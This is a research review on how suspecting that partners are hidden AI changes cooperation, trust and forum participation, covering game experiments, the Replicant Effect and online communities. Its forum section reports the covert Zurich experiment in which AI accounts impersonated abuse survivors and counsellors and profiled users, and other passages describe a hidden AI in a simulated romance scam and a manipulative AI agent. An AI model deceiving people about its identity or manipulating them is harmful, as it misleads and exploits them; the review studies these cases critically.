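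One explanation is that people treat a partner as human unless they learn otherwise, which amounts to setting p to zero. If so, players did this despite believing that others were likely to delegate. Each had just had the chance to delegate the same kind of decision to ChatGPT, and afterward they rated the likelihood that others would delegate at nearly 3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. They may have been reluctant to act on a suspicion that could be wrong.

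Another explanation is that ChatGPT always acted for a person, so defecting hurt a human whoever made the decision. If the rule is read literally, p was therefore always zero. That fits the hidden condition but wrongly predicts no penalty when people knew that ChatGPT was deciding. The explanation fits both results only if people care less about someone whom a machine represents.

Suppose a player gives a weight of 0.6 to a person who decides for themselves and 0.35 to a person whom ChatGPT represents. If the player knows they face ChatGPT, 0.35 × 5 = 1.75, which is less than 2, so the player defects. With a 41% chance of ChatGPT, the average weight is about 0.5, and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the player cooperates. This player would start defecting only when the chance passed 80%. The explanation works for this player, but others would be closer to the point of switching, so cooperation across the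 whole group should still have dropped somewhat.

An independent study found that people judge a machine differently even when it represents someone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, paid 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to predict how others would rate various ways of dividing money. People rated divisions by a language model acting for a person as less appropriate than the same divisions by the person, and thought it more acceptable to reject the model's offers. But they rated the same division as best in both cases. These results don't directly show that people feel less obliged to the person the model represents.

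The format of the questions may explain part of the result. Asking people for one answer for a human and another for ChatGPT encourages them to give different answers, and players in the hidden condition did not face this contrast. The format cannot fully explain the machine penalty, because participants in the study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues each saw only one label and still reacted to it. But it could make the gap between known and suspected AI look larger than it is.

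An experiment could separate these explanations by telling each group of players a different chance of meeting a machine, say 10%, 40% or 80%, and asking each player for only one decision. If people treat uncertain partners as human, cooperation should stay level until the chance is close to 100%. If they weigh the harm by its probability, cooperation should fall with each increase in the chance.

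### When other people may be asking an AI

People can also suspect that a human partner has consulted a machine. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied this at the University of Bonn with 241 online participants, who knew they would be in groups of four. The main comparison involves 161 people who were told they could not use AI. Of these, 81 read that the other members of their group had received the same message, and 80 read that not every member was explicitly prohibited from using AI, so some might be deciding with its help. Only this information differed between the two conditions. A third set of participants was allowed to use AI, which made the statement true.

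They played two games. In the first, a *public goods game*, each member had 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. A token was worth 1 to a member who kept it, while a contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four members, including the contributor:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

If everyone contributes everything, each gets 32, and if nobody contributes, each gets 20. But contributing a token always costs the contributor 0.6. The *weakest-link game* had the same range of choices, now described as hours of effort, and everyone's return depended on the laziest member:

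payoff = 20 − own effort + 1.6 × lowest effort in the group

In this game, players do best by working exactly as hard as the others. Someone who puts in 20 hours ends up with nothing if another member puts in none.

Average contributions were 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, a drop of 22%. Average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.40, or 18%. (The paper gives 29% and 21% because it divides by the lower figures.) Atella-Suri and Kube had expected effort to rise, reasoning that people with AI advice would see that high effort is best for everyone.

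The drops are large but imprecisely estimated. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for the fall in contributions that runs from slightly below zero to 4.4 tokens, and the interval for effort is almost the same. Everyone played the weakest-link game second, so the two results don't independently confirm each other.

Every member of the group was certainly human and made the final decision, so neither caring only about humans nor a habit of treating unknown partners as human can explain the drops, if they are real. In the weakest-link game, expectations offer a simple explanation. People expected about 2 hours less effort from others who might use AI, and they reduced their own effort by about the same amount. In the public goods game, expected contributions hardly changed, but participants believed that others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate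 (6.61 tokens instead of 8.64), and they felt less close to group members who might use AI.

Participants had good reason to be unsure what an AI would recommend. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the public goods game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54 and nothing in 43. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort in 81 runs and Gemini recommended the maximum in 95.

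Several differences could explain why this experiment found a penalty and the study by Dvorak and colleagues did not. One is that players in a group of four have more people to worry about. If each of the other three has a 41% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is 79%, and in the weakest-link game one low choice is enough to reduce everyone's payoff.

The rules in Bonn were also unequal. The people who contributed less had just learned that others might have a tool denied to them, whereas every player in the hidden condition of the ChatGPT study had a turn at delegating. The Bonn participants may have resented the inequality, or felt less bound to a group whose members played by different rules. They might have reacted the same way if the others could have consulted a friend instead, and a control group told this would show how much of the effect comes from AI. Without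 that control, the experiment is better evidence about unequal access to AI than about suspicion in general.

### How suspicion can increase cooperation

In all of these studies, suspicion either lowers cooperation or leaves it unchanged. In repeated games it could instead raise cooperation, because the suspected machine may return favors and punish defection. The argument starts with two selfish people who play the prisoner's dilemma ten times and know when it will end. In round 10, defecting pays more and there is no later round to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can change round 10, so they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With the payoffs Dvorak and colleagues used, each player earns 30 points, although both could have earned 50.

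In experiments, people usually cooperate for a while anyway. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this without assuming that anyone is kind. In its model, one player sees a small chance that the other can only play *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

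A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. A selfish player compares defecting throughout with cooperating until the partner defects, and defecting in round 10 in any case. Against tit-for-tat, the cooperative plan earns 9 × 5 + 8 = 53 points, while constant defection earns 8 + 9 × 3 = 35. Against a constant defector, the cooperative plan earns 28 and defection earns 30. The player risks 2 points to gain 18, so cooperating is better if

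18q ≥ 2(1 − q)

which means q ≥ 10%. In a game of n rounds with these payoffs, the threshold is 1/n. The longer the game, the less suspicion it takes.

Two selfish players can cooperate for many rounds if one thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat. If the suspected tit-for-tat player defects first, they reveal that they are selfish, and both sides then defect until the end. That player therefore earns more by imitating tit-for-tat for most of the game.

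To prove this in general, Kreps and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. A lone defector gets a, and a lone cooperator gets b, which is negative. Let δ be the initial chance of a tit-for-tat player. With n rounds left, a selfish partner who breaks the pattern earns at most a and then nothing more. One who keeps imitating tit-for-tat earns at least δ(n − 2) + 4b − a. Imitation is therefore better whenever

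n > (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

This number does not depend on the total length of the game, so in a long enough game defection can occur in only a small share of the rounds. The bound is loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. With the payoffs from the ChatGPT study and δ = 10%, it guarantees imitation only when more than 92 rounds remain, though cooperation can be worthwhile in much shorter games.

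They also showed that even when both players know that neither is a tit-for-tat player, each can still gain by pretending to be one if one of them isn't sure that the other knows this. In a mixed institution, people could likewise act on what they think others suspect.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by including computers that played tit-for-tat among the possible partners. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe the experiment's four conditions in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each person made 200 decisions. In one condition, people played 20 games of ten rounds, with the same human partner throughout each game. Two others added a chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, 50% in one and 0.1% in the other. In the last, people met a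 new partner for every decision, so they could not build a reputation.

Overall cooperation was significantly higher with the 50% chance of a computer than in the other conditions. The 0.1% chance made no significant difference compared with human partners only, so merely mentioning computers did not significantly increase cooperation. Both results fit the theory, since the simplified calculation puts the chance needed for cooperation at about 13% in a ten-round game with Andreoni and Miller's payoffs. By the end of the experiment, more than 60% of people in each of the three repeated conditions cooperated in the first round, more than half still did so for at least six rounds, and fewer than 10% did in the last. Among people who met a new partner each time, cooperation ended below 30%.

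The comparison does not isolate the effect of belief, however. People with a 50% chance of meeting a computer really did meet one about half the time, and a tit-for-tat partner encourages cooperation whether or not anyone expects it. The first round of each game offers some evidence about belief, because the partner has not yet acted in that game. People with the 50% chance cooperated slightly less in that round than people with human partners only, and cooperated more only in later rounds. This pattern is consistent with the theory, which mainly predicts that cooperation will last longer, but also with an effect of the computer's presence alone. A cleaner test would tell people they had a 50% chance of meeting a computer and compare only the games in which both players turned out to be human.

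People also cooperate in these games for reasons other than reputation. Andreoni and Miller found that some people kept cooperating through 200 one-shot decisions, and concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic. Embrey and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Cox and colleagues that revealed how the second player had behaved in earlier games. This should have reduced the uncertainty that reputation depends on, yet cooperation rose. In a study by Mao and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays, and about 40% never defected first, even when this cost them a good deal.

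Whether suspicion could help depends most on what people think the machine will do. Even a selfish person has a reason to cooperate with a suspected tit-for-tat player, but not with a machine they expect to cooperate no matter what. In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player who expected a partner like this to keep cooperating for ten rounds could defect throughout and collect 80 points, compared with 53 from the cooperative plan against tit-for-tat.

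*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports an experiment in which people faced programmed partners, some labeled as bots and some as humans. Holding the label constant, the odds that people would cooperate were 2.5 times as high with a partner that played tit-for-tat, and 2.3 times as high with one that always cooperated, as with one that chose at random.

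## What people learn about each other when machines are hidden among them

People who deal with many strangers form an idea of how strangers behave and carry it into the next encounter. When some of those strangers are hidden machines, part of what people think they know about each other comes from machines.

### Choosing between two strangers

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts the trust game so that two trustees compete for the sender's points. In each round, a *selector* receives 10 points and meets two *candidates*. The selector can ask them a question, such as how many points they will return, and each candidate writes a reply. The selector then keeps the 10 points or gives them all to one candidate, who receives triple that amount and decides how many of the 30 to return. The selector gains if the candidate returns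 more than 10. Afterward, the selector sees what both candidates had decided to return, including the one not chosen.

The 975 participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The same three players never met twice, and nobody could build a personal reputation.

Study 1 compared 15 all-human groups with 15 mixed groups over nine rounds, without telling anyone whether bots might be present. Both kinds of group had the same instructions, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the bots' presence. Afterward, 83% of participants in mixed groups believed that their group had included a bot, as did 55% of those in all-human groups.

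The bots returned 19.1 points on average, and the humans in the same groups returned 11.4. The bots' replies were about 120 characters long, against 48 for humans, although the bots' instructions limited them to one sentence. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have earned more than the real selectors did. But when selectors invested, they chose humans 53% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. They made the best available choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in all-human groups. They still earned more than selectors in all-human groups because they often picked generous bots despite judging poorly.

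### How selectors misjudged humans and bots

*Misattribution* means crediting a machine's behavior to humans, or a human's behavior to machines. Jiang and colleagues asked selectors in every round how many points they expected each candidate to return, in order to detect it.

| Candidates | Points returned | Points selectors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in all-human groups | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Humans in mixed groups | 11.4 | 12.8 |
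| Bots in mixed groups | 19.1 | 13.7 |

Selectors in all-human groups were about right about how many points candidates would return. In mixed groups, they expected slightly too much from humans and far too little from bots. The error about humans grew between the first and last rounds, according to the team's conference paper on the first two studies, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9. In the last round, they expected 13.7, and the humans returned 9.7.

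Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors credited the bots' generosity to humans. That can explain why expectations rose, but more than half of the growth in selectors' error came from humans returning less without selectors noticing. Candidates in all-human groups also returned less in the second half of the game, yet selectors' expectations in those groups stayed close to the actual returns on average. The bots probably made the decline harder to notice, because a selector who met a stingy human in one round and a generous bot in the next saw no clear trend. However, the last-round figures are noisy.

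A dislike of machines does not explain the poor choices in Study 1, because whether a candidate was a bot made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for how much the selector expected from each candidate.

They also fitted a standard model of learning, in which a belief moves part of the way toward each new result:

new belief = old belief + α × (points returned − old belief)

Suppose α is 0.2 and a selector who expects 13 points gets 19 from a bot. The selector's expectation rises to 14.2. If the selector can't tell bots from humans, the next candidate benefits from that rise, whether human or bot. Likewise, a disappointing human lowers expectations of the next bot. Jiang and colleagues compared a model with one belief about all candidates to one with separate beliefs about humans and bots. The model with separate beliefs predicted selectors' answers better only when selectors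 could see who was a bot.

### What changed when selectors could see who was a bot

In Study 2, all 300 participants read that some candidates could be bots, and in half the groups icons showed which ones were. At first, this disclosure made selectors less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds, they chose humans 53% of the time and bots 36%, and otherwise kept their points. They did not expect bots to return less, so the bias resembles the reluctance to cooperate with a known AI seen in other games. But in the last five rounds, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%.

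By the last round, selectors who saw the icons expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They still underestimated the bots, but only by about 2 points. Over the whole game, they earned 2.7 points per round less than they could have, compared with 3.9 less for selectors who did not see the icons.

Disclosure also helped selectors judge promises. The bots kept theirs, while humans tended to return less than they had promised, especially in later rounds. Selectors who could see who was a bot learned to believe the bots' promises and discount the humans'. Selectors without that information never learned that the bots' promises were reliable.

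Study 3 extended the game to 18 rounds and found the same reversal when icons identified the bots. Even without icons, selectors chose bots more often than humans in the second half, 50% against 41%. They had apparently begun to learn from the replies alone who was reliable, though they also kept their points more often than before.

Disclosure probably worked so well because the bots behaved alike. They all used the same model, and the amounts they returned varied much less than the amounts humans returned. Selectors who knew a candidate was a bot therefore knew almost everything they needed. The label "AI" would be much less useful in a market where agents run on many models with different instructions.

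### How the human candidates responded

In Study 1, human candidates competing with generous bots returned about as much as candidates in all-human groups and wrote replies of the same length. Selectors also chose them about as often (44% of the time, against 46%), so the humans had little reason to return more or to write like the bots.

When humans were selected less often because of the icons, they responded by returning less. This kept their earnings steady in Study 2, but in the longer Study 3 their earnings still fell in the second half. Their average return did not fall clearly below 10 points, the level at which investing in them breaks even. In most of the mixed groups, humans wrote longer replies for a few rounds and then shorter ones toward the end.

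Jiang and colleagues think that anonymity discouraged humans from competing. A candidate who returns 15 points instead of 10 gives up 5, but the selector can't recognize that person later and only comes to think slightly better of humans in general. In Study 2, selectors chose humans more often in groups where humans returned more, but all the human candidates shared that benefit, however many points each had given up. Names or ratings might change this by letting generous people earn individual reputations.

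### The Replicant Effect

Suspecting that AI is involved can also change how much people trust each other when it isn't. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments, run before most people had encountered fluent language models, in which participants rated from 0 to 100 how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves. In the first experiment, some participants read that AI had written every profile, and others that the hosts had. Both groups' ratings averaged 66.6. In the second, participants read that the set mixed both kinds, and the more they suspected AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. The researchers named this the *Replicant Effect*, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

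The second experiment can't show which came first, because readers may also suspect AI when they already distrust a host. The third experiment used profiles that earlier readers had found either AI-like or human-like, and randomly varied what 208 new readers learned about them. These average ratings are calculated from the published regression:

| What readers were told or asked | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles |
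|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels on the AI-like ones | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, and readers first rated how likely that was for each profile | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Readers trusted the AI-like profiles slightly more than the others when they thought hosts had written everything, and less when they thought AI had written some. The change was smallest without labels, the condition closest to ordinary suspicion. Most of the change came from higher ratings for human-like profiles, while the AI-like ones lost less than a point. Each condition had about 50 readers, so the overall trust levels are uncertain, but the change in the gap between the two kinds of profile is more reliable. Readers who believed AI had written some profiles seem to have favored some human hosts over others because of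 their writing style, without clearly losing trust in hosts as a whole.

The effect also appeared when profiles were labeled, so it does not depend on uncertainty about who wrote them. People who thought AI had written every profile trusted the hosts as much as anyone else did, so a general distrust of AI writing cannot explain the effect either. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that readers consider who wrote a text only when authorship varies from one text to the next.

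Later evidence for the effect is mixed. Kadoma and colleagues list reports of it from chats, online dating and email, but they use the name for any loss of trust caused by suspected AI, even when people don't think they are seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no effect.

*Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) is the closest recent parallel. In two experiments, 2,000 people watched videos of speakers telling true or false stories. Software had retouched some speakers or replaced them with animated avatars. These changes reduced trust, especially when some speakers used avatars and others did not. However, viewers were no more likely to think that speakers who used the software were lying, and they detected lies equally well with and without it. Because avatars are obvious, the study shows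 how people react to a visible mixture and provides little evidence about suspicion.

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested how people judge posts when they have no particular reason to suspect AI. They asked 214 people to rate LinkedIn posts from before 2020, some original and some revised by AI, without mentioning AI beforehand. The revised posts scored 0.02 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.13. When asked later, participants recognized only 43% of the revised posts. Those who said they had judged posts by whether the writing sounded like AI rated the revised ones lower, though this is only a correlation. Joos and colleagues argue that the Replicant Effect occurs only when readers are actively asking who wrote a text.

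Readers have more reason now than in 2019 to ask whether AI wrote what they are reading. TechSpot's *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI* reports that more than 70% of vacation rental managers have adopted AI in some form. It quotes a guest who asked a host which messages came from AI and later canceled the booking.

Staying silent about AI can also make readers suspicious of people who never used it. In *LLM or Human?*, when nobody disclosed whether AI had helped, readers often became suspicious even of research abstracts that humans had written entirely. They trusted abstracts more when they knew that a language model had helped, perhaps because researchers seem honest when they admit to using AI. This is the opposite of the penalty for labeled Airbnb profiles.

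Readers may also blame machines for bad human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical Amazon reviews and found that 4.4% accused a book of being AI-written. Some reviewers offered evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. If humans wrote some of those books, the reviewers made the reverse of the mistake in the partner-selection game, where humans got credit for the bots' generosity.

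### Judging everyone by the average

Selectors who can't tell humans from bots have to judge each candidate by what they know about all of them. If p is the probability that a candidate is a bot, the selector should expect

p × (average bot return) + (1 − p) × (average human return)

Hidden generous bots protect selfish humans from the consequences of their behavior. If half the candidates are bots that return 19 points and half are humans who return 11, a selector with no other information should expect 15 from everyone, which overestimates each human and underestimates each bot by 4 points. If the humans returned only 5 points, the average would still be 12, and investing would still be profitable. The average would not fall to 10 until the humans returned only 1 point.

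Real selectors expected about 13 points from both types, closer to what humans returned than to the average of 15. They may have started with reasonable expectations of humans and learned slowly.

Someone with a clue about which candidates are bots can use a different p for each candidate. If a selector thinks that a candidate who writes a long reply has an 80% chance of being a bot, and one who writes a short reply a 20% chance, the selector should expect 17.4 points after a long reply and 12.6 after a short one. A human who writes a long reply therefore benefits from the bots' good reputation. Readers in the Airbnb study also judged hosts by their style, but they trusted hosts less when the style seemed machine-like. The formula can't fully explain that study, because it predicts the least trust when AI has written every profile, but trust did not fall at all in that case.

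People may also judge a group as a whole because they can't see what each member does. In the group game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players received only anonymous, combined feedback about the others' contributions. Their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether a teammate was labeled as AI.

Labels don't stop this kind of averaging, because people generalize about everything with the same label. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Jiang and colleagues say misattribution could also happen among humans, if people from different groups behave differently and others can't tell them apart.

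### Exploitative bots and longer relationships

The bots in the partner-selection game were generous without being told to be. When Jiang and colleagues gave the same prompts to other language models, all but one, a small Mistral model, returned more than humans. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) also found that language models returned more than people in a one-shot trust game (23% to 32%, compared with 17%). But ChatGPT trusted others much less with a selfish persona than with an unselfish one. A company that deploys agents to make money could give them selfish instructions.

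Suppose the hidden bots return 2 points instead of 19. If half the candidates are bots, a selector should expect 6.5 points from each candidate and would do better to keep the 10. The humans would have returned 11, but they lose the investment because selectors can't recognize them. The share of bots at which investing stops paying solves

11 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 10

which gives p = 1/9, or about 11%. So few bots can do this much damage because humans return barely more than the selector gave up. If humans returned 15 points, it would take about 38%.

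Jiang and colleagues did not test selfish bots, so this is only a calculation. People might blame bad experiences on bots even when they can't tell who is a bot, and so keep their good opinion of humans. That seems possible, since more than half the participants in all-human groups thought a bot had been present. But a selector who thinks well of humans still has to decide whether to trust a candidate who might be a bot.

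An exploitative bot may also seem more trustworthy than a person until it takes advantage of someone. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) simulated a romance scam in which participants talked with a human and a hidden AI for seven days. Participants reported trusting the AI more, although some briefly doubted that it was human. The partners also asked participants to install an app, to test whether that trust could be exploited. A victim who discovers such a fraud without learning that a machine carried it out will probably become more suspicious of people.

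Averaging should matter less when people deal with each other repeatedly under the same name, because they can judge one another individually. But in other ways the partner-selection game made learning unusually easy. Selectors saw what both candidates would have returned, whereas people outside a laboratory seldom learn how someone they turned down would have behaved. The bots also kept the same style and level of generosity for up to 18 rounds. Selectors who had learned to recognize the bots by their long replies would have to start again if a new model wrote replies as short as a person's.

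## Online forums when members suspect that others are AI

People in online forums seldom learn which of the strangers they argued with were machines, but members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, did. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. On April 26, 2025, the forum's moderators revealed in *META* (2025), preserved by the AI Incident Database, that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written arguments there for months.

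### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft report, describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each selected post from November 2024 to March 2025. Another model picked one in a knockout tournament, and the researchers posted it from one of their accounts after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. Some replies drew only on the post itself. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for guessing personal details falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

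Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, replies based only on the post 17%, and replies in the forum's own style 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The comparison is rough because the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, which were later missing from the forum. The human rate also counts every direct reply, including low-effort ones.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In about 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers can't check a stranger's life story the way they can look up a statistic, so a forum like this one depends on members believing what others write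 about themselves.

The researchers report that no member suggested that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because the forum's rules apparently discouraged members from saying so. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that Rule 3 did not stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts under that post. Members who had doubts earlier may have kept quiet or not replied.

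The moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space" and filed an ethics complaint. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, but argued that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands of the researchers. The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, and trust was a recurring theme, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

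### The deception and the suspicion it left

The experiment on r/changemyview wronged the people its AI accounts profiled and misled, and would have wronged them even if nobody had found out. Suspicion began in April, after the accounts had stopped posting in March, and it falls on people who did nothing wrong. For example, when a real survivor of abuse posts there now, readers know that an AI told a similar story.

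Right after the announcement, Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would trust that they weren't engaging with bots, and whether the community could serve its mission if they didn't. One reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article wrote that they change their mind online only when they feel they are talking to a person, and that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI became common. Another saw no problem, arguing that a comment's effect comes from its words, no matter who wrote them. Even if the university is right that few individuals suffered serious harm, the forum itself may have been harmed.

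This is a promising natural experiment because the researchers' bots had stopped before members learned about them, so a change in members' behavior after April 26 would be a belief effect. If members became suspicious, deltas should have fallen most for new accounts and for arguments based on personal experience, compared with a similar forum. No study seems to have tested this, and Jaidka and Ahmed examined only the bots' text. A study would also have to account for newcomers attracted by the publicity and for other people's bots, which may not have stopped in March.

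In the laboratory study *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked with a manipulative AI agent and then learned its real incentive. Afterward, they trusted AI in general less than before. But they had known all along that the agent was an AI. People who discover that a supposed human was a bot might instead lose trust in strangers.

### Whether people still take part

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans how interested they would be in joining organized political discussions. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a discussion, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to a human. Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34). This is a small effect, about 0.15 standard deviations, since the standard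 deviation of answers was about 2 points. Respondents also expected a somewhat worse discussion with AI, by about 0.22 standard deviations.

The reluctance came mostly from people who were already wary of AI. Each point on the scale of perceived AI risk increased the penalty by 0.13, so the predicted penalty for someone two points below average is 0.30 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.04. If AI mainly puts off people who distrust it, those who remain in a discussion will be more favorable to AI than the public is.

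The survey gives little guidance on what people do when they suspect that another member is a machine. It recorded stated intentions, and nobody had to attend anything. The AI was also a facilitator, not a participant, and respondents knew which tasks it would do. Someone who dislikes an AI summary of their views might not mind arguing with an AI, or might mind it far more.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI tools, and each of the others had one: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation. In groups without tools, participants believed on average that 13.8% of the other participants were using AI, compared with 38% to 44% in groups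 with tools.

Participants with AI tools wrote longer comments. With the chatbot, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. None of the tools improved how people rated the discussion. Ratings of comment quality fell in the groups with the chatbot and the conversation starters, and dislikes rose in all the groups with AI. Readers may have been harsher because they suspected AI or because they disliked wordy comments, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

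Participants also thought that 39% of the others were using AI, but 94% had used the chatbot at least once. Yet only 13% to 16% of comments overlapped directly with the chatbot's text. Many people had asked it to check a fact or talked with it about the topic. Forum members who ask "who here is using AI?" may therefore mean quite different things.

For *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), Chakraborty, You and Banerjee placed AI accounts in a test forum in November 2026. Over four days, 221 students at an American university discussed Thanksgiving memories in nine threads. Three threads were all human, three included generic AI agents, and three included agents with personas based on real Reddit users. The agents had ordinary display names and no AI labels, but all the students had read in the consent form that AI agents might take part.

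| | Humans only | Generic AI | AI with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought someone was AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| Comments per person | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to AI, per person | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Would take part again (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

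Students in the all-human threads suspected AI almost as often as those talking with it. This level of suspicion did not stop them from talking, but the setting made it easy to continue because they earned course credit, had to post at least once, and were discussing a holiday. The same suspicion might matter more in a political argument.

Because everyone read the same warning, the differences in the table are presence effects. They don't show whether the warning itself reduced posting, because no participants were told that everyone in their thread was human. With about 74 people per condition, the difference in the share who posted a second time has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even before accounting for people in the same thread influencing each other.

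Chakraborty and colleagues argue that quick replies from AI keep people in the conversation, because those who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again. But no one in the all-human threads got a reply that fast, and just as many people there posted again. People who stay longer are probably more likely both to get involved in an exchange and to post again. The generic agents may also have diverted attention from other people. In threads with these agents, nearly half of people's replies went to an AI, and replies between people fell by about a quarter, although with three threads per condition this could be chance.

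In the older study by Yan and colleagues, people thought bots were more common after sorting Twitter profiles. The study measured perceptions and support for regulation, but not whether people posted less.

### Accusations in threads

Gilbert moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer history questions in depth. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) writes that members increasingly accuse each other of being AI or using it. The community does get AI-powered bots, but they are rarely the ones accused. The accused are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years.

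Gilbert gives no counts, and no study seems to have measured how often forum members accuse each other. The closest figure is from Amazon, where 4.4% of critical reviews called a book AI-written. Moderators see many accusations but not a random sample of them. They may also remove obvious bots before members can accuse them, which would make members seem worse at spotting AI than they are.

Still, most of the accused are probably human. Gilbert cites an estimate that about 5% of Reddit's content is AI-generated. If 5% of posters are AI, the reader in the earlier example would flag 35 AIs and 285 people among 1,000 posters, so 89% of the accusations would be false. That share may be even higher on a forum that requires long, polished answers, because its best human writing shares features with a language model's output.

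According to Gilbert, the accused are often people with disabilities and people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries. When Kadoma and colleagues showed readers names and photos, suspicion did not vary consistently with ethnicity. Accusers on Reddit usually see only a username and text, so they may be reacting to a formal or unusual style. This would lead to more accusations against some groups even if accusers did not know who belonged to them. Nobody has tested this explanation on AskHistorians.

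AskHistorians removes public accusations, so the discussion can continue without an argument about who wrote what. The accused person may still leave, and Gilbert reports seeing this happen. A single suspicion can end a conversation on a dating site. The Reddit threads collected for *RealityTest* (2026) include one by a Bumble user whose match took him for a bot and stopped answering.

Reddit users often sympathize with people who say they were falsely accused of using AI. *Accused* (2023) examined 49 Reddit threads from the first months after ChatGPT's release, mostly about students whose teachers suspected them of using it. In 38 of the threads, the poster claimed to be innocent. Commenters offered support and advice and argued about the reliability of AI detectors, though some later complained that such posts were "getting old". These students chose to tell their story to strangers, and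 their accusers were not in the thread. A member accused by another in the middle of an argument can expect less sympathy, particularly from people who already disagree with them.

Mentioning AI does not always derail a thread. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) studied an online health community where posters often mentioned AI openly, for example to ask how its advice compared with other sources. Depending on the poster's experience, responders left the AI part unaddressed in 67% to 84% of threads and focused on helping the person. They seldom rejected an AI's claim outright, and when they did, the claim was usually risky and easy to check. However, these posters had brought up AI themselves, so responders had no hidden author to expose.

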